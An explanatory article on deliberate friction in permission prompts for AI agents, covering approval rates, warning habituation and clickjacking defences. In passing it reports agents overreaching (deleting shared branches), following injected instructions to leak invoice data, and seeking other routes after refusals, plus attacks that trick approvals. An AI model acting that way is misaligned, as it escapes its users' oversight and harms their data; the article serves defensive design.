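# Deliberate friction in interfaces where people authorize AI agent actions

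## What a permission prompt does and how an approval can go wrong

A permission prompt is a request for a person to approve or deny one action before an AI agent carries it out. An agent here is a language model that uses tools to work on a task a person gave it. It chooses its own steps, which can include running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money. Prompts exist because the agent can choose wrongly. It may misunderstand the task, go beyond what the person asked for (overreach), or follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a document it reads (prompt injection).

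People approve nearly all of these requests. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of them, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Designers of browser warnings and consent screens faced a similar problem earlier, and one of their answers was friction, meaning time, effort or an extra step deliberately added before a choice takes effect. It is still unclear whether friction can make people approve agent actions more deliberately without driving them to switch the prompts off.

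Permission prompts also appear outside programming tools. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents, including chatbots with access to a user's email and an agent that works on desktop files. Four asked for approval at least some of the time. The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, controls a remote browser and gave users no chance to approve or deny anything. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action that fell under a permission policy, and the researchers found no way to grant approval in advance.

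### From proposal to execution

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's log of agent misbehavior. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a project's code. Some branches are stored on the programmer's machine and others on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their machine.

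The model cannot delete anything directly. It produces a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool (here, the command line) and gives the exact command. Claude Code, the program around the model, receives the call and checks it in a fixed order that Anthropic documents for developers. It first runs hooks, which are scripts that a user or an organization adds and that can refuse the call. It then checks deny rules, ask rules (which force a prompt), the session's permission mode, and allow rules (saved instructions that let a class of actions run without a prompt). With manual prompts switched on, a call that no step settles goes to a person. Because deny rules come before allow rules, a deny rule for every command to Amazon's cloud also blocks the one command that a narrower allow rule permits. In the branch case, the listing would normally run without a prompt because Claude Code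 allows read-only commands, but the deletion would need a person's approval.

The example prompt in Anthropic's documentation shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`) and four possible answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands that start this way; yes, and switch to automated review; and no. If the user answers yes, the command runs. If the user answers no and adds a comment, the model receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and continues working. A no without a comment stops the turn.

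Claude Code, rather than the model, enforces permissions, so instructions to the model affect what it attempts but not what Claude Code allows. A refusal covers only one command, however, and the model may look for another way to do the same thing. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about such decisions. One had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which then stopped asking and carried on. The practitioner could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. By contrast, the second answer on Claude Code's list covers much more than it appears to beside a plain yes, because it saves an allow-rule that applies in future sessions anywhere in the same code repository.

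There are three ways besides allow-rules to do without a prompt. Automated review gives the decision to a model that checks each action and lets it run, blocks it or passes it to a person. A sandbox limits what an action can reach once it runs, for instance by blocking network access. In bypass mode, the agent acts without asking and nothing else reviews its actions. These can be combined, and OpenAI describes Codex's controls as two layers: a sandbox mode for what the agent can technically do and an approval policy for when it must ask.

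Automated review has recently taken over much of this work. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and its current documentation lists it as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Claude Code still prompts the user when an ask rule requires it, and it returns to manual approval after the reviewing model has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. People should therefore see fewer prompts, and a larger share of those prompts should involve actions that could do damage.

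### Three failures behind the same yes

When a person approves an action they should have refused, the software records the approval but not why the person made the mistake. The remedy depends on the cause.

People sometimes approve an action by accident. A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, was typing a message when an approval popup opened and captured the Enter keypress. "There goes my workspace files," the user wrote in a forum post, *1.5.5 Popup grabbing &lt;enter&gt; key again wiping out code*, about a version from August 2025. According to the user, the bug had been fixed once before. A post about a much later version, *ENTER for search interface conflicts with ENTER for agent approval dialog*, describes pressing Enter in a search box and approving an agent's request instead. Claude Code had a similar bug. According to Anthropic, pressing Shift+Tab inside the comment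 field of a file prompt in older versions approved the action for the rest of the session and discarded the comment. These reports show that accidental approvals happen but are little evidence of how often. An attacker can also cause an unintended approval through clickjacking, which tricks a person into clicking a control that they do not see or do not mean to use.

Paying closer attention would not have helped the Cursor user, whose finger was already coming down, but a change to the dialog can. Klukas, in *fix(permissions): ignore all keys briefly after dialog opens*, made the permission dialog of Crush, an open-source programming agent, ignore the keyboard until typing has paused for 200 milliseconds, for up to 1.5 seconds in total.

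In the second failure, the person means to click but has not read the request. Salerno and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey in which 107 practitioners answered questions about permissions: 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. The true share of careful readers is probably lower, since people tend to overstate their own diligence. Some of the inattention comes from habituation, in which people respond less to something they see repeatedly without consequence, and some comes from hurry. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which makes a fast assistant less useful.

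The screen did show the information the person needed. Most prompts have a decisive field, the part that distinguishes a safe request from a dangerous one. In the branch case, it is the word in the command that points to the shared server. A remedy for this second failure has to get the person to look at that word and think about it.

In the third failure, the person cannot judge the request however carefully they read it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Midway, a vendor's note with hidden instructions leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and the recipient, and the file name is ordinary.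 The action is forbidden because of where the file's contents came from, and an ordinary prompt has no field that shows this.

Hossain and colleagues also tested such prompts on volunteers. Those who saw only a short description of each action approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests, even though they took a median of 16 seconds per decision, too long for reflexive clicking. A longer wait would not have given them the information that the description left out.

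### Where the idea of useful friction comes from

Interface designers usually try to remove obstacles. The case for adding some back draws heavily on Cox and colleagues, who defined design frictions as points of difficulty in a person's use of a technology. They also described "microboundaries", small obstacles that give a person a brief moment to reflect before rushing from one context into another. They compare these to a credit card frozen in a block of ice. The owner can still spend the money, but has to wait for the ice to melt and may reconsider.

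*The Framework of Security-Enhancing Friction* (Distler, Lenzini and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to computer security. It starts with physical examples that work even if people don't understand the reason for them. A speed bump makes speeding uncomfortable but still possible, and a gap at the side can let bicycles through. A cash machine holds back the money until the customer has taken the card. The paper defines security-enhancing friction as friction that makes risky behavior less common and worsens the user's experience only briefly. If the experience does not recover, people abandon the product. Its invented example is a newspaper's sign-up page whose button moves and fades, without explanation, each time a visitor tries a weak password. Distler and colleagues offered their own examples as illustrations that still needed empirical tests.

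The speed bump analogy fits permission prompts imperfectly because the right answer to a prompt is usually yes. A road designer knows in advance that slower is safer, and the designer of a browser warning knows that going back is nearly always the safe choice. Friction that only makes approval less attractive would stop useful agent actions as well as dangerous ones.

Distler and colleagues list many ways to add friction, including extra steps, manual input, low contrast, sound and vibration. Five kinds are the main candidates for permission prompts.

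| Kind of friction | What it does | Failure it could address |
|---|---|---|
| Activation delay | Keeps the approve button inactive for about a second or less | Unintended click |
| Required interaction | Makes the person swipe over or retype text before approving | Approval without reading |
| Enforced wait | Keeps the approve button inactive for several seconds or more | Approval without reading or thought |
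| Forced reading | Holds the text on screen for a set time, or tests the person on it | Approval without reading |
| Layout | Changes what the prompt shows, where, and how the choices look | Approval without reading; too little information to judge |

Layout only partly fits the definition of friction. Moving the approve button below a long text adds effort, but printing the recipient's address in bold may reduce it. Layout still belongs in the comparison because it is the only one of the five that can help with the third failure.

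### Two approval rates

To test whether any of this works, Hossain and colleagues measured two rates for each interface. The unsafe approval rate is the number of unsafe requests people approve divided by the number they see. The legitimate approval rate is the same fraction for requests that deserve approval. The first rate is the obvious measure of safety, but an interface that makes people reject every request would bring it to zero and leave the agent useless.

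An invented example shows how the two work together. Suppose people see 100 unsafe and 100 legitimate requests. With a plain prompt, they approve 40 unsafe requests and 80 legitimate ones. Design A shows every request in alarming red. Design B keeps the original colors and moves the decisive field to the top.

| | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Correct decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
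| Plain prompt | 40% | 80% | 140 |
| Design A | 20% | 60% | 140 |
| Design B | 20% | 80% | 160 |

Designs A and B both halve the unsafe approvals, as the first column shows, but only B makes people better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones. A made people warier of both kinds. It removed 20 unsafe approvals and 20 legitimate ones, which is no better than chance, and the gap between the approval rates for legitimate and unsafe requests stayed at 40 points. Under B the gap grew to 60 points, because all 20 of the approvals it removed were unsafe.

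The difference grows when unsafe requests are rare, as they presumably are in ordinary use. If 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and the rates stay the same, users of the plain prompt approve 4 unsafe actions and reject 198 legitimate ones. Both designs reduce the unsafe approvals to 2. Design B does this without increasing the number of legitimate requests rejected, while Design A raises that number to 396, or 99 extra rejections for each additional unsafe action stopped. That may still be worthwhile if one unsafe action could wipe a company's database. But Design A's gain comes from making users more cautious, and an administrator could achieve much the same effect by adding a few deny rules.

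Real results tend to fall between A and B. Hossain and colleagues compared the short description with an interface that restates the user's original instruction and explains what the pending action would do, given the earlier steps. With the fuller interface, participants approved 24.2% of unsafe requests, down from 55.0%, and 85.8% of legitimate ones, down from 91.7%. The gap between the two approval rates widened from about 37 points to about 62, so most of the change looks like better judgment, with a little added wariness. Each interface had only 20 participants, and half of the requests they saw were malicious, which may have kept them more alert than people are at work.

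The 97% approval rate in Claude Code does not show how well people judge requests, because it combines safe and unsafe ones. If one request in a hundred is unsafe, a flawless reviewer has an approval rate of 99%, and one who approves everything without reading it has a rate of 100%. Telling these reviewers apart requires knowing which requests were unsafe, and the surest way to know is to plant unsafe requests in an experiment.

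## How attention falls as prompts repeat

Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind before it made automated review the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked with the agent in an environment built for the study and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior the vendor was measuring.

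People refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). Automated review blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and the other figures in this table were calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
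| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either check could stop a command, the two together would have caught 943 commands, only six more than automated review caught alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that automated review blocked but just 5% of those it let through, so they did worse on the commands where a second check would have been most useful.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The block rate of automated review stayed flat. Habituation would produce a decline like this, but it cannot account for most of the failures, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. Some may not have recognized the danger. Others may have arrived already used to clicking through dialogs, or may not have cared about an environment that held none of their own work. Anthropic did not report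 whether the vendor timed the swap at random. If the timing was not random, part of the decline could reflect differences between testers who had seen many prompts by then and those who had seen few.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the numbers. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result to justify a new default. The planted commands were the kind of destructive and irreversible actions it had built the reviewing model to stop, although a clearly dangerous command should have been easy for people to catch too. A programmer might look harder at a command aimed at a real database than at one in a test environment. Anthropic also did not report how often the testers approved legitimate commands. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted the finding that constant confirmation prompts do not lead to safe behavior, but wanted independent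 confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resistance to prompt injection.

People do much better when bad requests are common. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes about 409,000 decisions from a browser game its author built, in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two thirds of them. But players also raised false alarms, blocking a routine command that clears out old build files 45% of the time. Only about a fifth of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Players missed more threats toward the end of a game, which could reflect falling attention or, as the author noted, the clock running out.

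Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found something similar with 113 people without a professional software background. They supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which were overreach. Those who approved each action individually blocked about 6 percentage points more overreach than automated review did. That difference is within the study's margin of error, but it is far from the 75-point deficit of Anthropic's testers. The tasks, people and reviewing models all differed between the studies, so the cause is unclear. Still, neither the players nor Yan's participants had to get through dozens of harmless prompts before the first bad one.

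### What repetition does to attention

In habituation, the response to a repeated stimulus weakens, which psychologists call the response decrement. The response recovers at least partly after a rest, and the weakening can carry over to a new stimulus that resembles the old one (generalization). According to the criteria collected in *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways*, habituation is faster when the stimulus comes more often, and recovery becomes much slower after a very large number of repetitions. Someone who answers an agent's prompts all day may therefore habituate quickly and recover slowly.

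*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) uses dual-process theory, which dates from 1970, to explain why attention falls as warnings repeat. When a person first sees a warning, they form a mental model of it. At the next warning, the brain automatically compares the screen with that model, without the person's awareness. If the two are similar enough, the person pays less attention to the screen and relies on the model. A permission prompt's frame, heading and buttons stay the same from one request to the next, so the match can be almost perfect even when the field that should determine the person's answer is new.

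Habituation often occurs together with habit, but the two are different. A habit is a learned action that a cue sets off, such as pressing Enter when a dialog appears. Habituation happens earlier, at the stage of noticing, and requires no action. Vance and colleagues describe it as an organism's involuntary filtering of whatever has not mattered in the past, so telling people to be more careful is unlikely to prevent it.

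Falling attention also makes a record of past approvals hard to interpret. Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep working rather than growing trust. A tool that offers to save an allow-rule after ten consecutive approvals could therefore be basing a standing permission on inattention.

### A week in a scanner and three weeks in an app store

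Most earlier studies of habituation to warnings packed many exposures into a single session, so they could not show how habituation changes overnight or over weeks. Vance and colleagues ran two longer experiments. In the first, 15 people lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour at the same time each day for five days, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each day they saw 260 images for three seconds each and rated how severe the content was. The images included 40 different security warnings, each shown four times. Half of the warnings changed appearance from one showing to the next, while the rest always looked the same.

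The changes came from an earlier study. *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016) tested 12 variations and used brain scans to identify the four that held attention best: an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle as the warning appeared, and a zoom.

Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as the warnings repeated, and so did the number of fixations, the brief stops the eye makes as it takes in an image. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017), an earlier report on the same experiment by Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, describes a dramatic drop after the second exposure. By the eye-tracking estimates, people made about a quarter of a fixation less with each repetition within a day, or roughly three quarters of a fixation less by the fourth showing. Overnight they regained a little over a third of a fixation, about half the loss.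 Over the week, the average fell from 9.1 fixations per image to 7.35.

Although the participants were looking less, they still rated 99.8% of the images and continued to rate security warnings as more severe than ordinary software screens. A person who answers prompts promptly and plausibly may therefore not be reading them.

Changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline in attention but did not stop it. Within a day, fixations on the changing warnings fell about a third more slowly than fixations on the fixed ones, and over the whole week about a fifth more slowly. Attention to the changing warnings did not recover any better overnight. The sample of 15 people was small, though typical for scanner studies, and participants saw 260 images in half an hour, which nobody does at work. The experiment also measured only how people looked at the warnings, and people might glance at a familiar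 warning and still make the safe choice.

The second experiment measured choices. Vance and colleagues built an Android app store and told students that an unrelated company ran it. Every weekday for three weeks, the students installed and ranked three apps from a new category. Before each installation, the store showed a short list of the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students never to install an app that requested permission to charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time, or sell their browsing data. A quiz at the start confirmed that the students knew the four forbidden permissions, each of which would appear as one line in the list.

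Of the 102 students in the analysis, 55 saw a warning with a fixed design and 47 saw one whose design changed every time, using 16 versions. On average, they saw fewer than five warnings a day, and about a third of the warnings contained a forbidden permission.

| | Risky apps refused at the start | Risky apps refused after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed warning | 87% | 55% |
| Changing warning | 87% | 76% |

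The statistical model behind these figures estimates the odds of refusal, meaning the chance that a student refuses a risky app divided by the chance that the student installs it. With the fixed design, each additional warning lowered the odds by a little under 3%, so they halved about every 26 warnings. With the changing design, they halved about every 58 warnings. The students saw about 71 warnings each over the three weeks. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of refusal, but that estimate is imprecise.

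Part of the decline may have been reasonable learning instead of habituation. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app, so they may have concluded that the warnings signaled no real danger. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that it applied equally to both groups. The 21-point gap between the groups at the end must therefore come from the design, but learning could still explain the 11-point fall among students who saw changing warnings. People who approve agent actions have even more reason to conclude that prompts signal no real danger, because nearly all of the actions they approve turn out fine.

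The analysis also covered only the risky apps, so the results do not show whether students refused more safe apps too. Unsafe approvals fell with the changing design, but the jiggling and flashing may have made students warier of all apps. Novelty held up fairly well for three weeks at five warnings a day, but Anthropic's testers could see fifty prompts in one session, and sixteen versions would soon become familiar at that rate.

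Both groups in the table refused 87% of risky apps at first, so a study that ended on the first day would have found no benefit from the changing design. The opposite mistake, overestimating a design, is probably more common. An unfamiliar delay or extra step gets attention partly because it is new, so a short study overstates the design's lasting effect. People can get used to swiping over text just as they get used to clicking a button.

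Most studies of agent approval are too short to detect this decline. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment made much better decisions with a fuller explanation, but they judged only 12 requests each. Yan's participants judged at most 18. To test whether such gains last, researchers would need to plant an unsafe request after at least 50 ordinary ones, the point at which Anthropic's testers had fallen to 5%. They would also need to do so again on later days, because attention partly recovers overnight.

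### Carry-over from ordinary notifications

People can become habituated to a warning before they ever see it. Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested this in *The Fog of Warnings* (2019) with 600 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants had ten seconds to sort each picture of Batman as a photograph or a cartoon. After each picture, a small box showed their score, and they had to click "continue" to go on. The box was styled after the one the Firefox browser uses to ask permission to share the user's location.

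Each person saw one security message, and then the job ended. Half saw it after the first picture, before any score boxes, and the rest saw it after the fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14 boxes. The message was one of four copied from Firefox. Two of them, a location request and a request to install a browser extension, looked much like the score box. The other two, a dialog for saving a program and one for opening a spreadsheet that contains macros (small programs that can carry malware), looked quite different. The participants believed the messages came from real websites, and one later wrote of pausing to "panic".

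The paper reports its results as odds. Converted to percentages, the share of people who accepted the risky option was roughly as follows.

| Security message | Resembles the score box | Accepted after 1 picture | Accepted after 15 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share location | Yes | 25% | 46% |
| Install extension | Yes | 25% | 39% |
| Save program | No | 3% | 3% |
| Open macro spreadsheet | No | 13% | 8% |

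Fourteen harmless clicks nearly doubled the rate at which people accepted a location request they had not seen before in the task. To check whether tiredness explained this, Vance and colleagues showed another group a picture of a yellow duck in place of the security message. People responded to the duck no faster after 15 pictures than after one, but with repetition they responded faster to the two lookalike messages and moved the mouse more quickly across security messages.

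The evidence that habituation carries over to similar-looking messages is stronger than the evidence that a different look prevents it. About 60 people saw each message at each position, so 3% is about two people, too few to rule out a sizable change in either direction. Response times to the save dialog fell by a statistically detectable amount, although the paper groups that dialog with the unaffected messages. The result for the extension request is also borderline. The whole job took about five minutes, so some of the speedup may have come from people learning where to click.

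A later paper by the same group, *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2025), supports the claim about appearance with better evidence from two field experiments and a brain-scanning study. The researchers found that carry-over from ordinary notifications to warnings shrinks when the warning looks different or requires a different kind of response. They also argue that carry-over is unconscious, so it can occur even when people can consciously tell the two apart. Adding the heading "security warning" may therefore do little if the box still looks like an ordinary notification.

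Programming agents tend to present every permission request in the same way. A request to run tests and a request to delete a production database can appear in the same box, with the same choices and the same key for yes. Each routine approval then makes the dangerous request a little easier to miss, even if the person has never seen that command before. Designers miss this effect when they consider prompts one at a time, because an unnecessary prompt for a harmless command seems to waste only a few seconds. Adding the same friction to every prompt does not help, because if all of them are red and have a three-second wait, that becomes routine too and the dangerous request still does not stand out.

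In Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval but only 3% of its permission requests. Plans are longer than permission prompts, appear less often and look different, which may help keep people's attention. But people also reject safe plans because they prefer another approach, so the comparison is weak evidence about attention.

Removing routine prompts should help, but a modest cut may not. One group in Yan's study set standing rules in advance, so they saw about 11 prompts instead of 18. They approved more overreach than the people who judged every action. Writing the rules may have changed how they saw the remaining prompts, so the result does not rule out a benefit from fewer prompts. Still, it is risky to assume that people will study the remaining prompts just because there are fewer of them.

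## Brief delays that block accidental and tricked clicks

Even a person who reads every prompt carefully can approve one by accident. They may be about to press a key when the prompt appears, and the keypress can then approve the action before they have seen the prompt. Programmers call this a race condition, a fault in which the outcome depends on which of two events happens first.

Ruderman (2004) described the problem in web browsers in *Race conditions in security dialogs*. A malicious page could ask visitors to type the word "only" and open a software-installation dialog as soon as they typed the n. The y that followed pressed the dialog's Yes button. A double-click also worked, because the first click opened the dialog and the second landed on its button. Firefox, Internet Explorer and Opera were all vulnerable. Ruderman noted that advanced users were the most exposed, because they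 type and double-click faster than they react to anything unexpected. Many people who approve agents' commands are programmers who type that fast.

### Why half a second helps

People typically need a few hundred milliseconds to react to a change on a screen, according to *Clickjacking* (Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues, 2012). An activation delay makes a prompt ignore approvals for slightly longer than that after it opens. If a permission prompt opens and captures the keyboard just as a person is about to send the agent a message, a keypress meant to send the message won't approve the request during the delay.

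| Time since the prompt appeared | What happens | Without a delay | With a 500 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The prompt opens while a finger is moving toward Enter | | |
| 80 ms | Enter goes down | The action is approved | Nothing happens |
| 300 ms | The person notices the prompt | Too late | Still time to decide |
| 500 ms | The delay ends | | Approval becomes possible |
| 4,000 ms | The person has read the request and answers | | The answer counts |

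Software can safely discard a press that lands before the person could have reacted to the prompt, because it cannot be an answer. The delay has to be longer than a slow reaction, but any extra time only makes people wait. Huang and colleagues took the two delays they tested from figures on double-clicking. In a 1984 mouse experiment, 250 milliseconds was the most common gap between the two clicks, and 500 milliseconds is the longest gap that Windows accepts by default. But an attacker can slow people's reactions by distracting them. Ruderman therefore thought a minimum safe delay would be hard to establish, since an experiment would have to keep people as busy as an attacker could.

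The clock also has to measure how long the person has been able to see the prompt, which may be much less than the time since the software created it. Suppose another window covers the prompt after 50 milliseconds and closes three seconds later. If the delay kept running while the prompt was covered, it has already ended, and a click aimed at the closing window lands on a working approve button. Huang and colleagues built an Internet Explorer prototype that restarted the clock whenever the browser window gained focus (began to receive keypresses), the protected button moved or changed size, or something covering the button went away.

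The delay also needs to restart for each new agent request, because requests often come in a series. If a new request replaces the old one in the same box, an impatient double press of Enter can answer both. A small permission dialog described on pkg.go.dev, a documentation site for Go software, ties its delay to the exact request and skips it only when the same question is reopened.

### Two decades of adjustments in Firefox

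Bug reports from Mozilla, the organization behind Firefox, show how developers chose and maintained such a delay. Ruderman reported that the original delay on installing extensions was three seconds, but Mozilla's developers later remembered it as two. The install button showed a countdown, and some users mistakenly thought it was meant to make them read and set the delay to zero. By 2017, the general delay for security dialogs was one second, while the small popups that ask for access to a camera or location used 500 milliseconds.

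The developers explain their reasoning in *Add delay before an action can be taken on a persistent notification* (2017), a bug report that Andrew Swan opened. One commenter argues that a good delay should not be noticeable and that the button need not even look disabled. Someone who wants to start a video call has just clicked elsewhere on the page, so the delay ends before they notice the prompt and move the mouse to it. Someone whom the page has tricked into clicking does so before the button works. The commenter calls the original two seconds "ridiculous" and the countdown worse, but worries that 500 milliseconds is too short, and favors one second for every dialog unless users notice the delay. The cancel button can work immediately because only approval is dangerous.

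Developers can unknowingly break a delay that users do not notice. The developer who took on Swan's bug found that the delay on Firefox's popups had restarted when a window gained focus only by accident, and that an unrelated repair had stopped those restarts. After a two-line fix, a tester found that a click on Linux could still grant permission at once. Firefox was responding to the mouse press before it received the signal that the window had become active, and the delay restarted only on that signal.

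A page can also defeat a delay by changing which window has focus. Mozilla's *File action dialog tampering* (2008) credits the security researcher Michal Zalewski, who posts as lcamtuf, with showing this. He gave the details in *File action dialog controls vulnerable to refocus race*. On some file dialogs, the timer kept running after the dialog lost focus, so the buttons became active while a decoy window hid them. A developer who checked the code found that the timer did restart when focus returned, but for only 250 milliseconds. The repair lengthened that delay. Another developer thought two seconds would be "painfully long" and one second safer than half a second for people with slow reactions.

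Mozilla's *Delay following click events in file download dialog too short* (2016) describes another problem with a 250-millisecond delay, eight years later, in Firefox on Macs. Chancel's *Download "open file" dialog delay is too quick* had shown that a page could hide a download dialog behind a popup until the dialog's delay ran out, then close the popup on the first click of a double-click. The dialog was protected for only 250 milliseconds after it regained focus. One developer doubted that a real user would fall for this but knew people who double-click slowly enough for it to work. Firefox 44 raised the delay to one second and moved two dialogs onto shared code, because each had its own version of the timer.

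The 2023 flaw arose because a popup took about as long to disappear after a click as the delay on permission prompts lasted, according to the security company Tenable. A page could exploit this to lure people into clicking where the button that grants permission was about to appear. A fixed delay makes this kind of trick easier because attackers know how long to wait.

### Success rates under each defense

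Huang and colleagues measured how well such defenses work. In February 2012 they paid people on Mechanical Turk 25 cents each for a task of about a minute. Each person faced one simulated attack, in some cases with a defense in place. They analyzed results from 2,064 people.

In the double-click test, a dialog asking for access to the person's Google account opened under the pointer after the first click. For some groups, the dialog had an activation delay. For another, it used pointer re-entry, which ignores clicks on a new dialog until the person moves the pointer off it and back on.

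The attack in the other main test was harder to defend against. People played a fast clicking game for a chance at $100, and a fake pointer drew their eyes away from the real one. A Facebook Like button then appeared under the real pointer about half a second before the expected click, to allow for the activation delay. The table counts only people who clicked the first time their pointer reached the button, because those who moved around it before clicking had probably seen it.

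| Attack | Defense | People caught |
|---|---|---|
| Double-click | None | 43 of 90 (48%) |
| Double-click | 250 ms delay | 2 of 91 (2%) |
| Double-click | 500 ms delay | 1 of 89 (1%) |
| Double-click | Pointer re-entry | 0 of 88 |
| Clicking game | None | 78 of 84 (93%) |
| Clicking game | 500 ms delay, pointer re-entry and a frozen screen around the button | 42 of 77 (55%) |
| Clicking game | The same, with a 20-pixel margin around the button | 12 of 73 (16%) |
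| Clicking game | The same with the margin, plus 250 ms after the pointer enters | 6 of 77 (8%) |
| Clicking game | The same with the margin, plus 500 ms after the pointer enters | 3 of 73 (4%) |
| Clicking game | The same with the margin, plus 1,000 ms after the pointer enters | 1 of 71 (1%) |

Even a 250-millisecond delay protected nearly everyone from the double-click attack, although Mozilla's developers considered that too short. Both can be right, because the simulated page was not built to work around the delay, unlike the pages in Mozilla's bug reports, and with about 90 people in a group, the true failure rate could be several times the 2% observed. The 48% success rate for the undefended attack is probably too low as well, because the dialog took more than half a second to load for 31 of the 46 people who let the attack time out.

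Pointer re-entry showed no statistically significant advantage over the delays. Huang and colleagues still prefer it because an attacker can wait out a delay but cannot move the person's mouse. It also lets people click as soon as they move the pointer onto the dialog.

The clicking game shows why a single timer is weak against an opponent who plans around it. The largest improvements came from the margin, which made it clear when the pointer had reached the button, and from a delay that started when the pointer arrived. The three entry delays differed too little to rank.

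Some clickjacking doesn't depend on timing. In another of the experiments, people tried to click a "skip this ad" link with a fake pointer while the real one sat over a webcam dialog. Of 72 people, 31 granted access to their webcam, compared with 4 of 68 when there was no trick. Stopping the page from replacing the pointer cut the number to 12 of 72. Freezing everything else on the screen when the real pointer came within 20 pixels of the dialog cut it to 3 of 72. Muting the sound or graying out the surroundings as well brought no further gain in the experiment.

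In *Clickjacking Revisited*, Akhawe, He and colleagues (2014) challenged the assumption behind all of these timers, that people perceive whatever has been visible for long enough. A draft web standard had adopted the core of Huang and colleagues' design, with a default delay of 800 milliseconds. Akhawe and colleagues built five small games that led people to click a Like button even though it had been in full view for at least a second. One trained players to watch a corner of the screen while they clicked in the opposite corner, where the button later appeared. Another taught a quick sequence of movements that was hard to interrupt. Across 568 participants, the games' success rates ranged from 20% for the learned sequence to 99%, with the corner game at 55%.

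These rates may be too high. Akhawe and colleagues excluded people who said in a survey that they had clicked on purpose, using the same questions as Huang and colleagues, who had found the answers unreliable. In Huang and colleagues' game with the one-second entry delay, the attack succeeded on 25 of 38 people according to the survey method, but on 1 of 71 according to the pointer records. However, Akhawe and colleagues argue that their games were prototypes that a real attacker could improve. Whatever the true rates, showing something on screen for a second does not guarantee that people have looked at it.

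They also considered an entry delay, but it does not help in the corner game because the pointer is already in place, and a game could train people to move the pointer out and back. The only strong defense they found was a second confirming click, preferably in an unpredictable place. That doubles the work of every approval, and they noted that Facebook and Twitter had been unwilling to impose it.

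People who approve actions on a phone have less protection against tricked taps, because a touchscreen has no pointer that can leave a dialog and return, and its software cannot tell where a finger is about to land. Huang and colleagues expected that a delay after the dialog appears would still help on touchscreens. Akhawe and colleagues thought that only the second click worked equally well on touchscreens and computers.

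These results apply more directly to agents in browsers than to agents in terminals. A browser agent may ask for approval beside a hostile page, much as in these experiments. In a terminal, an attacker who has planted instructions in a document may cause a prompt to appear, but usually cannot draw a fake pointer or see when the person is about to press a key. For terminal agents, the results are mainly useful as evidence about accidental approvals, which are easier to prevent because no attacker is timing the prompt.

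### Keypresses that reach an agent's prompt

Cursor's forum documents both the accidents and the difficulty of preventing them. In the two weeks after the version in which a user lost their files to a stray Enter, newer versions drew the opposite complaint in *Enter key short cut not working on macOS to run terminal command*. These versions moved focus to the code editor when the agent requested approval, so pressing Enter added a blank line to a file, and sentences meant for the agent ended up in the source code. Several users wanted Enter to approve again, and one called it natural muscle memory. Another had run commands unintentionally "several times" and called the behavior dangerous. Cursor's team announced a fix that made Enter work again. The accidental approval from a search box came later, in version 3.2.

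Claude Code's extension for the editor VS Code had a similar fault, according to SynapseAI's *VS Code*, which reposts a user's bug report. The approval box took focus while the user was typing, so pressing Enter, Space, 1 or 2 could approve the request. The suggested workaround is a script that automatically approves file edits and every command that does not contain one of two dangerous phrases, which also removes most deliberate approvals. The command to delete branches on a shared server, in the case from Anthropic's log, would probably have contained neither phrase.

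Approval can even happen when nobody touches the keyboard. Claude Code release notes reprinted in Matins (2026) describe a fault that made the program treat messages from scheduled tasks and other software as keyboard input. Since the fix, these messages can no longer approve a pending action. A delay would have offered little protection because the messages could arrive at any time, so the software has to check that an approval came from a person.

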